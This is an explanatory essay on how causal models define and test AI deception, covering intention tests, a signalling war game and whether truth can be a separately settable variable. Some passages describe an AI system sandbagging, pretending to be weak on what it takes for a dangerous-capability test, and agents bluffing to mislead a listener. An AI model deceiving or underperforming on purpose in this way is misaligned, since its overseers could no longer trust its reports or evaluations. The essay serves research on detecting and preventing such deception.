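# Logically related variables in causal models of AI deception

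## What does a causal model of deception contain?

Deception, in the ordinary sense, means getting someone to believe something false on purpose. AI safety researchers want to know whether AI systems do this, and some have tried to define it exactly enough that a program could check a system against the definition. The most detailed attempts use causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation. The equations show how each variable depends on the others and what would change if someone set one directly. A causal model of deception needs variables for things such as what the speaker says or does, what the facts are and what the listener ends up believing. Some of these variables influence each other causally. Others are related by definition, which causal models have trouble handling. For example, whether a statement is true depends on the statement and the facts,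 but they don't cause it to be true the way a match causes a fire.

Researchers disagree most about whether deception requires intention. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) does not require it. It defines a system as deceptive when its signals lead a receiver to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system, whatever happens inside the system. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) illustrates the problem with judging by outputs alone using an imaginary machine that flips two coins. One coin decides whether the machine announces that it will or will not trade on insider information, and the other decides whether it will or will not admit this to the user. A quarter of the time the machine trades and conceals the trade, which looks like deceit. But the coins are independent, and nothing in the machine selects concealment because of its effect on the user.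 This is still true if the coins are weighted to make that outcome more common. Shkolnikov therefore reserves the word "deceit" for an output that misrepresents what the system knows, with intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve some objective.

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt, 2023) gives the definition of deception that matters most here. The definition requires intention but tests for it through behaviour. It applies to causal models that contain agents, so it helps to start with a model that has none.

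### Variables, equations and interventions

In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) model a forest fire with three variables, each with the value 0 or 1. L represents whether lightning strikes, ML whether an arsonist drops a lit match, and F whether the forest burns. If either cause is enough, the equation for F is F = max(L, ML). If a fire needs both, it is F = min(L, ML). The model's graph has an arrow from one variable to another whenever the second depends directly on the first, so arrows run from L to F and from ML to F.

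The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language, where the right-hand side determines the left but not the reverse. If a stray firework sets the forest on fire, F becomes 1, but L and ML do not change. Similarly, a drop in air pressure lowers a barometer's reading, but forcing the needle up does not change the weather.

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant and leaves every other equation alone. Suppose lightning strikes and the arsonist drops the match, and we intervene to set ML to 0. In the model where either cause is enough, F = max(1, 0) = 1 and the forest still burns; preventing the fire requires setting both L and ML to 0. In the model where a fire needs both causes, setting ML to 0 is enough. So two models can match on what actually happened (lightning, match, fire) and still imply different counterfactuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia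 of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, such models predict the effects of interventions and entail the truth value, or the probability, of counterfactual claims.

L and ML get their values from outside ("exogenous") variables, which stand for whatever the modeller does not want to explain, such as the weather or the arsonist's motives. A *setting* assigns a value to every exogenous variable. As long as the arrows never form a loop, a setting and the equations together determine every other variable, so any randomness in the model comes from which setting occurs.

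Halpern and Hitchcock note that once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, and you can in principle check them by experiment. There may be no single right choice of variables, though not every choice is a good one.

### Adding agents

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends causal models to cover agents that make choices, such as speakers and listeners. Its structural causal games have three kinds of variable. Chance variables behave like those in the forest fire. Each decision variable belongs to an agent and has no equation until that agent picks a *policy*, a rule that gives its action for each thing it might observe. Utility variables are numbers, and each agent wants its own to be as high as possible on average. When making a decision, an agent sees only the variables with arrows into that decision.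 Once every agent has a policy, every decision has an equation and the game becomes an ordinary causal model. The usual prediction for how agents will play is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs.

The running example is a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy and chooses whether to go to university. An automated hiring system observes the worker's education but not their temperament. The worker gains 5 from a job offer and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working, or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from rejecting a hard worker.

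Interventions now come in two kinds, because agents can react to them. If you force the worker into university after everyone has settled on a policy and without the firm's knowledge, the hiring system treats the degree as before. If you instead assign university places by a fifty-fifty lottery and tell the firm before it chooses its hiring rule, a degree carries no information. If half of all workers are hard-working, the firm then does best by hiring everybody, and the worker averages 4.25 (5 for the job, less half of an average study cost of 1.5). Hammond and colleagues call these post-policy and pre-policy interventions. The distinction doesn't matter for forest fires, since lightning has no policy to revise, but it matters for deception because the 2023 definition of intention depends on which policy an agent would pick if some outcome were already certain.

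### The three clauses

Later papers restate the 2023 definition in nearly the same words, among them Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, and Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*. A speaker deceives a listener about a proposition φ if:

1. the speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision;
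2. the listener believes φ, and φ is false;
3. the speaker does not believe φ.

The intention clause excludes accidents, and the clause about the speaker's own belief excludes honest mistakes. A speaker that persuades you of a falsehood it also believes has misled you but not deceived you. None of the clauses requires a lie, since, as Starace and colleagues point out, a speaker can deceive with a true statement, a strategic omission or any other action.

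Here, a proposition φ is a Boolean formula that combines statements such as "X = x" using "and", "or" and "not". "The speaker is strong" is a proposition if the model has a variable X for the speaker's strength. A proposition needs no equation because the values of the variables determine whether it is true.

The intention clause only requires the speaker to intend to produce a decision, whereas in the everyday notion of deception the speaker intends to produce a false belief. The definition's treatment of belief helps explain this difference. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed φ to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed φ to be false. Starace and colleagues call this "acceptance", to avoid any claim about what goes on in the agent's mind. If the agent would act the same whether it had observed φ to be true or false, its behaviour does not reveal what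 it believes about φ. Because belief in this sense shows up only in decisions, it is natural for the speaker to aim at a decision.

Inferring beliefs from behaviour is fairly common. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a similar approach, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system holds a belief to the degree that treating it as an agent with that belief helps us predict what it will do. The paper warns that this gets harder with language models, because their apparent beliefs shift with context and they readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. The two-part test is narrower than Dennett's, since it depends on one comparison, between what the agent does after seeing that φ is true and what it does after seeing that φ is false.

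### How to test for intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) develops the test for intention at length. Alice waters her plants and they grow. She would not water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would no longer want the fire if he were guaranteed the money, but he would want it just as much if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. Bob therefore intends to get the payout but does not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

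In general, an agent intends an outcome if making that outcome certain would make some alternative policy at least as good for the agent as the one it actually follows. Written out, with π for the actual policy, π̂ for an alternative and U for the agent's total utility, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_{\pi|W}}]$$

The left side is what the agent expects to get from π. The right side is what it would expect from π̂ if an intervention held the variables in Y, in the settings W, at the values they would have had under π. If the inequality holds, securing those values was the reason to prefer π to π̂.

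Neither Y nor W may contain anything superfluous. Y can have several members because people can act for several reasons. In another of the paper's examples, Alice gives to charity to help others, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and no single reason would have been enough. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, which she does not intend, and this is excluded from Y because it is superfluous. W is needed because an agent may intend an outcome only in some settings. For example, a spy sends false signals to lure submarines into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine wanders into the minefield by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause that, even if the outcome was welcome.

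You can also run the test without knowing the agent's utilities, by making the outcome certain and checking whether the agent changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that this behavioural test agrees with the utility-based one if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and abandons a policy only for a strictly better one. They tried the behavioural test on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 with a handful of demonstration prompts. When a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call emergency services. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

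The test worked less well on another prompt. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make a bomb. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with explosives until the extra sentence named them, or that it had, and the explicit mention tipped the balance from helpfulness towards harmlessness. On either reading, the extra sentence was meant to fix only what the user knew, but it also affected GPT-4's response by naming the explosive. Experimenters can often fix a variable for a language model only by adding a sentence to the prompt, and that sentence usually changes other variables too.

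### The war game

The standard worked example is a small signalling game, which Sahbane and colleagues set out in full. The speaker is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the speaker knows which. The speaker defends or retreats, and the listener sees this and then attacks or holds off. A strong speaker gets 1 for defending, and a weak one gets 1 for retreating. Both types get 2 for avoiding an attack. The listener gets 1 for attacking a weak speaker or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise.

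Suppose the listener attacks only if the speaker retreats. The speaker has four deterministic policies, and their average payoffs follow from the numbers above. The last column gives the payoffs if the listener were certain not to attack.

| Speaker's policy | Listener attacks only after a retreat | Listener never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Defend if strong, retreat if weak (the honest policy) | 2.8 | 3.0 |
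| Always retreat | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Retreat if strong, defend if weak | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The top two rows of the middle column are for a speaker that always defends and an honest speaker. A speaker that always defends is never attacked, so it always gets 2, plus 1 more in the nine games out of ten when it is strong, for an average of 2 + 0.9 = 2.9. An honest speaker gets 3 when it is strong. When it is weak, it retreats, which earns it 1 but brings on an attack, so its average is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Always defending has the highest average of the four policies.

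The listener has no reason to change its policy either. If every speaker defends, a defence gives the listener no information about the speaker's strength. Holding off is right nine times out of ten, so it averages 0.9, compared with 0.1 for attacking. The speaker never retreats, so the listener's plan to attack after a retreat doesn't lower its payoff. The two policies therefore form a Nash equilibrium. The bluff would stop working if weak speakers outnumbered strong ones, because the listener would then do better to attack a speaker that defended. Against an honest speaker the listener would average 1, so bluffing lowers its payoff by 0.1 per game, the same amount the speaker gains.

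To decide whether the weak speaker deceives the listener about the proposition "X = strong", we first check whether it intends the listener not to attack. The speaker follows the always-defend policy, which is worth 2.9, while honesty is worth 2.8. If the listener were certain not to attack, honesty would be worth 3.0. This guarantee would remove the speaker's reason for bluffing, so the speaker counts as intending the non-attack. Under the rule about superfluous settings, it intends the non-attack only when it is weak. Guaranteeing the non-attack in that setting is enough to raise honesty to 3.0, because an honest strong speaker defends and escapes attack anyway. Guaranteeing it only in the strong setting leaves honesty at 2.8.

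The listener holds off. It would also have held off if it had observed that the speaker was strong, and it would have attacked if it had observed that the speaker was weak. It therefore believes that the speaker is strong, and this belief is false when the speaker is weak. The speaker defends whichever type it is, so its behaviour does not respond to whether it is strong, and by the two-part test it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak. All three clauses therefore hold when the speaker is weak. When the speaker is strong, the listener's belief is true and there is no deception, so the same policy deceives in one game out of ten.

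Sahbane and colleagues used this game to test two ways of training a speaker not to deceive. One removes the arrow from the speaker's decision to the listener's decision during training. The speaker can then gain only from its own action, and it learns the honest policy. In a second game, where influencing the listener is the speaker's only source of reward, this method left the speaker with nothing to learn. The other method, shielding, lets the speaker influence the listener but rejects any policy that a checking program finds deceptive. It produced the best honest policy in both games. Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy problems that can be solved on paper, so the results show that the definition can be run as a program but show little about real systems.

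For each setting, the checking program computes whether the speaker intends the listener's decision, whether each of them believes φ, and whether φ is true. It reports deception if the answers satisfy the three clauses. The graph of the war game has only five variables: the speaker's type, the two decisions and the two utilities. It has no variables for the truth of φ, the beliefs or the intention. The program works these out from the five variables, the equations and the policies, partly by computing what the agents would do in circumstances that never arise.

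Models of this family usually leave beliefs off the graph. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, note that multi-agent influence diagrams, the formalism that causal games extend, do not explicitly represent what each agent believes about the world or about the others' beliefs. They address this by giving each agent its own model. In their example, a human tests whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly, and the human can already see what those capabilities are. The AI system mistakes this for a test of dangerous capabilities in which the human sees only the report. In the AI system's own model, a highly capable system does best by pretending to be weak. In the real game, the human recognizes the deception and declines to deploy the system. The second model represents the AI system's belief, and the first still has no variable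 for it.

Other researchers would like to include belief and truth as variables in the causal graph, so that they can set them and observe the effects. An experimenter might want to change what an AI system believes without changing what it says, or to find out whether the truth of a statement affects the chance that the system makes it. But a causal model requires that each variable can be set separately from the others, and it is hard to see how anyone could make "X = strong" true while X stays at weak. It is therefore unclear whether the speaker's act, the facts, the truth of the proposition and the two agents' beliefs, all of which appear in the definition of deception, can each be a variable in the same causal model.

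## What does it mean for variables to be separately settable, and why is it required?

The variables in a causal model must be separately settable, meaning that someone could in principle set each one to any value in its range, whatever the values of the others. Philosophers call this requirement independent manipulability, or independent fixability.

### Every combination must be possible

The requirement that variables be separately settable applies to a model's interpretation, meaning what each value of each variable stands for. Mathematically, an intervention can set the variables to any combination of values, so no model violates the requirement before it is interpreted. McDonald points out in *Causal Models and Metaphysics* that a causal model has no real-world content until someone interprets it.

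Suppose a model has the variables V₁, …, Vₙ, and write R(Vᵢ) for the set of values that Vᵢ can take. The variables are independently manipulable if

$$\text{for every } (v_1,\dots,v_n)\in R(V_1)\times\cdots\times R(V_n):\quad \Diamond\,(V_1=v_1\wedge\cdots\wedge V_n=v_n)$$

The diamond means "it is possible that". Every combination of values, one for each variable, must describe a situation that could occur.

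In the war game, the speaker's type and the two decisions are separately settable. Each has two values, which makes eight combinations. Only two of these happen in equilibrium, because the speaker always defends and the listener never attacks. The other six are still possible. For example, a weak speaker could retreat and the listener could foolishly leave it alone. Adding a fourth two-valued variable whose value is fixed by definition by the other three makes sixteen combinations, but eight of them are contradictions. In general, if a definition fixes a variable with k values in terms of the others, only one in k combinations is possible.

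Checking variables two at a time does not show that all of them are separately settable. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, describes an opinion poll from which we can take three variables: which of two parties Betty supports, which Edward supports, and whether they support the same one. Any two of these can take any combination of values, but together they fix the third. For example, if Betty is a Democrat and the two disagree, Edward must be a Republican. Four of the eight combinations of all three variables are therefore contradictory.

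The poll also helps show how independent manipulability relates to an older condition, distinctness, which, according to McDonald, philosophers who use causal models universally accept. Distinctness requires that, for any two variables, it be possible for what any value of one represents to occur together with what any value of the other represents. McDonald suggests that independent manipulability seems to follow from distinctness, as long as "possible" means the same in both. But it doesn't seem to follow if distinctness only covers pairs, because every pair of values in the poll can occur together while some combinations of three cannot. So independent manipulability is the stronger condition, and deception models need it because the truth of a statement depends on both the statement and the facts.

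The requirement depends on what "possible" means. The philosophers Blanchard and Schaffer explain it in terms of logical and metaphysical relations. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, gives a longer list, saying that what is possible depends on the variables' "assumed definitional, logical, mathematical, mereological or supervenience relations" (quoted by McDonald). Mereological relations are those between parts and wholes (a car can't weigh less than the engine inside it). An example of supervenience is the relation between a picture and the dots that make it up, since the picture can't change unless some dot does. The list does not include the laws of nature or the limits of what experimenters can do.

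### From distinct events to independent fixability

The philosopher David Lewis analysed causation in terms of counterfactuals. Roughly, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Lewis added the constraint that a cause and its effect must not be logically related, because otherwise the analysis would count some logical relations as causal. For example, if Martha says "hello" loudly, she could not have done so without saying "hello", but saying "hello" did not cause her to say it loudly. Jaegwon Kim had raised the same issue in 1973.

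In Lewis's theory the constraint looks like a patch to block a bad example, but Halpern and Hitchcock argue that causal models provide a reason for it. Let H₁ be 1 if Martha says "hello" and 0 otherwise, and let H₂ be 1 if she says it loudly and 0 otherwise. A modeller who includes both variables has to make sense of an intervention that sets H₁ to 0 and H₂ to 1. This intervention is meaningless because Martha would have to say "hello" loudly without saying "hello". Halpern and Hitchcock doubt that any careful modeller would choose such variables, but add that it can be hard to tell when a model violates the constraint.

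Woodward came to the same condition from the philosophy of mind. Woodward (2008), *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms*, and the 2011 paper both deal with the causal exclusion argument, according to which your decision plays no causal role in raising your arm if the state of your brain is enough to make you raise it. An obvious test would be to hold the brain state fixed and vary the decision, but this is impossible if decisions supervene on brain states. In the 2011 paper, published in a journal in 2015, Woodward argues that the standard exclusion arguments are mistaken about what it is appropriate to hold fixed.

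Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, holds more generally that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis. Researchers who use different variables will often reach different conclusions about what causes what. McDonald cites Woodward repeatedly for independent fixability, along with Weslake, Yang and Zhong, but lists it as a candidate condition that, unlike distinctness, is not universally accepted.

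### What goes wrong when a combination is impossible

Modellers set variables in combination to tell one causal route from another. Suppose X influences Z, and both influence Y, with the equations Z = 2X and Y = 3Z − 6X. Raising X from 0 to 1 raises Z from 0 to 2, which adds 6 to Y, but X's direct effect subtracts 6. So Y stays at 0, and no intervention on X alone will change it. X is still a direct cause of Y under the test in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, which is whether some intervention on X changes Y while separate interventions hold every other variable at some value. Holding Z at 0 and raising X to 1 lowers Y to −6.

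This test breaks down when the combinations it relies on can't exist. Suppose that Martha's neighbour wakes if she says "hello" loudly and sleeps through anything quieter. Let N be 1 if the neighbour wakes. Here are two candidate equations for N:

| H₁ (says "hello") | H₂ (says it loudly) | N = H₂ | N = min(H₁, H₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

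The equations give the same value of N in the three rows that can happen and different values in the bottom row, which is impossible. They also give different graphs. With N = H₂, the only arrow into N comes from H₂. With N = min(H₁, H₂), there is also an arrow from H₁, because if you hold H₂ at 1 and switch H₁ from 0 to 1, the neighbour wakes. No experiment can show which graph is correct, since the experimenter would need Martha to say "hello" loudly without saying "hello". With these variables, the world doesn't determine which equation is correct, so we can't say whether saying "hello" is a direct cause of the neighbour's waking.

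Counterfactuals don't settle which equation is correct when a setting of the variables is logically impossible. Gallow, in *A Theory of Structural Determination*, reports a consensus that structural equations stand for families of counterfactuals, so that an equation is correct when the counterfactuals for every setting of the variables on its right-hand side are true. But on the standard account of counterfactuals, from Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, any counterfactual that starts from a logical impossibility is automatically true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. So it is true that the neighbour would have woken if Martha had said "hello" loudly without saying it, and also true that the neighbour would have slept, which makes both equations correct by this standard.

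### Which values belong in the same variable

We can easily fix Martha's case by using one variable with three values: she says nothing, says "hello" quietly, or says it loudly. This loses no information and leaves no impossible combinations.

Besides distinctness, McDonald gives two other conditions that everyone accepts. Exclusivity requires the values of a single variable to rule each other out, and exhaustivity requires that they together cover every alternative. Exclusivity and distinctness mean that two things should be values of the same variable only if they can't happen together, and values of different variables only if they can.

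Modellers can violate this requirement by using one variable for events that can vary separately. Halpern and Hitchcock consider an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. A modeller represents the rocks with one variable H, equal to 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does. But both rocks could have hit at once, or neither, so the two values are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. The bottle also shatters whichever value H takes, so the modeller can't use this model to show that Suzy's throw made a difference.

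A similar problem arises when one variable represents events at different times. Suppose a careless camper will go camping at the start of June unless there is a forest fire in May, and if he goes, his campfire will start a fire in June. A single variable for the forest could have the value 0 for no fire, 1 for a fire in May and 2 for a fire in June. The camper goes unless the value is 1, so intervening to start a fire in June would cause him to have gone camping beforehand, which is backwards. The single variable also makes fires in May and June exclude each other, although a forest could have both. Halpern and Hitchcock solve the problem by using one variable for each month.

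Exhaustivity fails when a modeller leaves out an alternative that matters. Halpern and Hitchcock describe soldiers who obey the highest-ranking officer whenever orders conflict. A sergeant and a major both order them to march. If the variable for each officer has only the values "orders a march" and "gives no order", the orders can never conflict, and the model can't represent that the soldiers obey the major. Each variable needs a third value, for some other order. Deciding which values to include takes judgement. McDonald asks whether a variable for the colour of a bell pepper has to include every colour in the visible spectrum or only the colours peppers come in.

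A variable's values can also depend on hidden assumptions. Suppose Jones dies suddenly just before his 80th birthday. Let D be 1 if he dies then and 0 if he lives on, and let B be 1 if he was born and 0 if he wasn't. When B is 0, D has no value, because Jones can neither die at 79 nor live on unless he was born. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that a modeller who includes D cannot then claim that Jones's birth caused his death.

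### The train that arrives either way

Impossible combinations can also change a verdict about what caused what. To see how, you need a definition of actual cause, which concerns what caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion. Halpern and Hitchcock use one that Halpern developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has four parts:

1. The candidate cause and the outcome both happened.
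2. You can hold some of the other variables at fixed values, not necessarily their actual ones, so that changing the candidate cause then removes the outcome.
3. If you put the candidate cause back, the outcome returns. It must return even if you release some of the variables you were holding, and even if you force some of the remaining variables back to the values they actually had.
4. The candidate cause contains nothing superfluous. If dropping a match caused a fire, then "dropping a match and sneezing" is not a cause of it.

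The Suzy and Billy example has separate variables for whether each of them throws and whether each rock hits the intact bottle. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it. Billy's hits if he throws it and Suzy's doesn't hit first. Suzy's throw is a cause, since if you hold Billy's throw at "no", the bottle shatters only if she throws. Likewise, if you hold Suzy's throw at "no", the bottle shatters only if Billy throws, so part 2 holds for his throw too. But Billy's rock never actually hit the intact bottle. Under part 3, you can set that variable back to its actual value, "doesn't hit", and then the bottle survives even though Billy throws. His throw is therefore not a cause. This argument depends on a state in which Billy throws, Suzy doesn't, and Billy's rock fails to hit. The equations would never produce that state, but it is possible because Billy could miss.

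In the train example, the state that the verdict depends on is much harder to justify. An engineer throws a switch that sends a train heading for a station down the left track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin before the station, and the train arrives on time. Intuitively, throwing the switch did not cause the train to arrive, because it would have arrived anyway.

Let S be 1 if the engineer throws the switch and 0 if not, and let A be 1 if the train arrives. In a model with only these two variables, A is 1 whatever S is. There is no other variable to hold fixed, so S = 1 is not a cause of the arrival.

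We now add two variables to the model, LT, which is 1 if the train goes down the left track, and RT, which is 1 if it goes down the right. The equations are LT = S, RT = 1 − S and A = max(LT, RT). In the actual case, S = 1, LT = 1, RT = 0 and A = 1. If we hold RT at its actual value of 0 and change S to 0, then LT becomes 0 and A = max(0, 0) = 0, so the train doesn't arrive. If we set S back to 1, LT and A both return to 1, whether or not we still hold RT at 0. All four parts of the definition are satisfied, so throwing the switch now counts as a cause of the train's arrival.

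The change of verdict comes entirely from a state in which the switch points right and the train is on neither track. LT and RT both describe the train's position, and the test holds one fixed while the other changes. Halpern and Hitchcock observe that the train can't be on both tracks at once, so (assuming there is only one train) the combination LT = 1, RT = 1 is impossible and the variables break the rule. The combination that produces the verdict, LT = 0, RT = 0, is slightly different because a train could be on neither track if it stopped or derailed. But nothing in the story stops or derails it, and the model has no variable for anything that would, so holding RT at 0 removes the train from the right-hand track without representing a cause.

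Halpern and Hitchcock replace LT and RT with LB and RB, which are 1 if the left or right track is blocked. The train arrives if the track it takes is clear:

$$A = S(1-LB) + (1-S)(1-RB)$$

The three two-valued variables besides A have eight combinations, all of which could happen. Either track, both, or neither could be blocked, whichever way the switch points.

This doesn't restore the common-sense answer by itself. Suppose the right track is blocked (RB = 1). Then the train arrives if and only if the engineer throws the switch, so S = 1 still satisfies the definition. But the verdict now depends on a blocked track, which is a real possibility that an engineer could check. Halpern and Hitchcock also extend the definition so that, when you change the candidate cause, you may only consider states at least as normal as what actually happened. If the tracks are usually clear, a blocked one is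 less normal than the actual situation, and the switch stops being a cause. People can still disagree about whether the switch was a cause, but they will be disagreeing about whether blocked tracks are worth considering.

### What the rule allows

Variables can be separately settable without being statistically independent, though the two properties are easy to confuse. Low air pressure causes both storms and falling barometer readings, so knowing the reading changes the probability of a storm. Yet anyone can push the needle up during a storm or down on a clear day. Even perfectly correlated variables can be separately settable. Under the honest policy in the war game, the speaker's type and action always match, but a strong speaker could still retreat.

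Variables can also be statistically independent without being separately settable. Suppose that Betty and Edward each choose a party by tossing a fair coin. Learning whether they agree then gives you no information about either person's choice, so agreement is statistically independent of each choice. But the three variables are still not separately settable, because the two choices together determine whether Betty and Edward agree.

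Another related idea is modularity, which concerns a model's equations. A model is modular if you can intervene on one variable without changing the other causal relations. In Gallow's example, two riflemen both fire at a deserter if their captain gives the order. If someone intervenes to make the left rifleman fire, the right one still obeys the captain, and the deserter still dies if either of them fires.

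Gallow also gives an example in which the variables are independently manipulable but modularity fails. Someone steps on a digital scale, and the force they exert determines the number on the display. Every combination of force and number is possible, since someone could re-zero the scale. Now suppose you keep the person off the scale by putting a dead five-pound rat on it. This sets their force to zero but also changes the relation between their force and the display, which now reads five pounds too high, so it does not count as an intervention on the force. Gallow argues that reading the equations as counterfactuals does not guarantee modularity, and proposes a different account of them for that reason. Whether or not Gallow is right, both conditions matter, because you can't predict what follows from an intervention without modularity, and some interventions don't describe anything if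 the variables aren't independently manipulable.

Variables can count as separately settable even if setting them separately is physically impossible. For example, the Moon's gravity causes the tides. Perhaps no physical process could change the Moon's pull without disturbing the tides in some other way, since a body massive enough to move the Moon would also pull on the sea. But we can still use Newtonian theory to work out what the tides would do if only the Moon's pull were different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward counts an intervention as possible when we can use well-grounded theory to work out what would follow from it, which no theory would let us do for Martha's silent "hello".

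A variable can also cause trouble on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an animal variable with the values lizard, kitten and raven. These values exclude one another, but we have no coherent idea of what it would be to change a particular raven into a lizard. Some statisticians have raised similar doubts about race and gender as causes. For other variables, such as total cholesterol, an instruction to change the variable could mean several things with different effects. These problems are separate from a failure of independent manipulability, and a set of variables can have one without the other.

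The rule allows variables to be causally related, and causal models would be useless if it didn't. A variable can satisfy the rule even when its equation completely determines its value, because an intervention can override the equation. Halpern gives the example of a lamp that draws on power source A when a switch is to the left and on source B when it is to the right. Both sources are on and the switch is to the right, so B is powering the lamp. In a model with only A, B, the switch and the lamp, the definition of actual cause makes A a cause of the light, because the lamp does depend on A if you hold the switch to the left. This seems wrong.

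Halpern deals with this by adding two variables: D, which is 1 when the lamp is getting power from A, and E, which does the same for B. The equation for D sets it to 1 exactly when A is on and the switch is to the left, and the lamp is lit if either D or E is 1. We can then repeat the test on A, holding the switch to the left. When we turn A back on, part 3 of the definition lets us force D to its actual value, which was 0. The lamp is then dark, so A is not a cause.

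That step sets D to 0 while A is on and the switch is to the left, which D's equation rules out. Halpern warns that D therefore can't simply be *defined* as "A is on and the switch is to the left", because then nobody could set it to 0 under those conditions. A modeller who adds a variable commits to being able to intervene on it. Here, the intervention might correspond to a faulty connection on the left-hand side.

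The same equation can express either a causal relation or a definition, though. Halpern concedes that nothing in the physical circuit corresponds to D, and calls it a "structuring" variable that helps a modeller describe what is going on. If D stands for power reaching the lamp through the left-hand connection, a loose wire can make its value differ from the one A and the switch would normally give it, so D is separately settable. If D is shorthand for the positions of A and the switch, its value can't differ from the one they define, so D doesn't meet the requirement.

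## Are an utterance, the facts and the truth of the utterance three variables or two?

The truth of a statement has no equivalent of the lamp's loose wire. Suppose an AI system reviews a program and reports either that it has a bug or that it is clean. Let X be 1 if the program has a bug and 0 if it is clean. Let M be 1 if the reviewer reports a bug and 0 if it reports that the program is clean. Let T be 1 if the report is true and 0 if it is false. T is then 1 exactly when M and X match:

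$$T = MX + (1-M)(1-X)$$

T is a *derived variable*, meaning that its value follows by definition from the values of certain other variables. If the program has a bug and the reviewer reports one, no fault or interference could make the report false. In this respect T's equation differs from the equation for a forest fire or a lamp, though it looks similar.

### Each pair passes and the triple fails

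Three two-valued variables have eight combinations:

| X (program has a bug) | M (reviewer reports a bug) | T (report is true) | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Only four rows of the table are possible, but across those rows any two of the three variables take all four combinations of 0 and 1. So every pair passes, as in the opinion poll, where the third variable was agreement between Betty and Edward instead of truth.

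Weslake's *Exclusion Excluded* (2024) requires that it be possible to set every *proper subset* of a model's variables to every combination of values. A proper subset leaves out at least one variable, so the largest proper subsets of {X, M, T} are the three pairs, and each pair meets the requirement. Read literally, the requirement allows a model with exactly these three variables. It even allows a model with only Martha's two variables, since each can be set to any of its values if the other is ignored.

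Weslake derives the condition from the test for direct causation, in which an experimenter sets every variable except the effect. That test gives absurd results for X, M and T. If the experimenter holds X at 1 and switches M from 0 to 1, T goes from 0 to 1, so the report is a direct cause of its own truth. If the experimenter holds X at 1 and switches T from 0 to 1 instead, M has to go from 0 to 1, so the truth of the report is a direct cause of the report. In the same way, each of the three variables comes out as a direct cause of the other two. You can't avoid these results by objecting that switching T by changing M is not a proper intervention on T, because that assumes M causes T and not the reverse, which the test was supposed to establish.

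Weslake aims to admit only variables that are not related by metaphysical necessity, but the wording is looser than that. This difference disappears once the model has a fourth variable, because {X, M, T} is then a proper subset of the model's variables. A deception model always has a fourth variable, since it needs a listener.

### What a model loses without a truth variable

Leaving T out doesn't make any equation harder to write. Suppose a user can check reports and installs the program only if the reviewer truthfully calls it clean. If L represents installing, then L = (1 − M)T. Substituting for T gives L = (1 − M)(1 − X), which doesn't contain T.

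If truth is not a separate variable, you can't ask what it does by itself while the report and the program are both held fixed. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) describes a similar problem with the hours a person spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else, which must add up to 24. Nobody can set all four to 7 hours, or measure how an extra hour of work affects a person's health separately from the effect of having an hour less for something else. The paper distinguishes a constraint like this, which holds by definition, from one that results from a mechanism that someone could replace.

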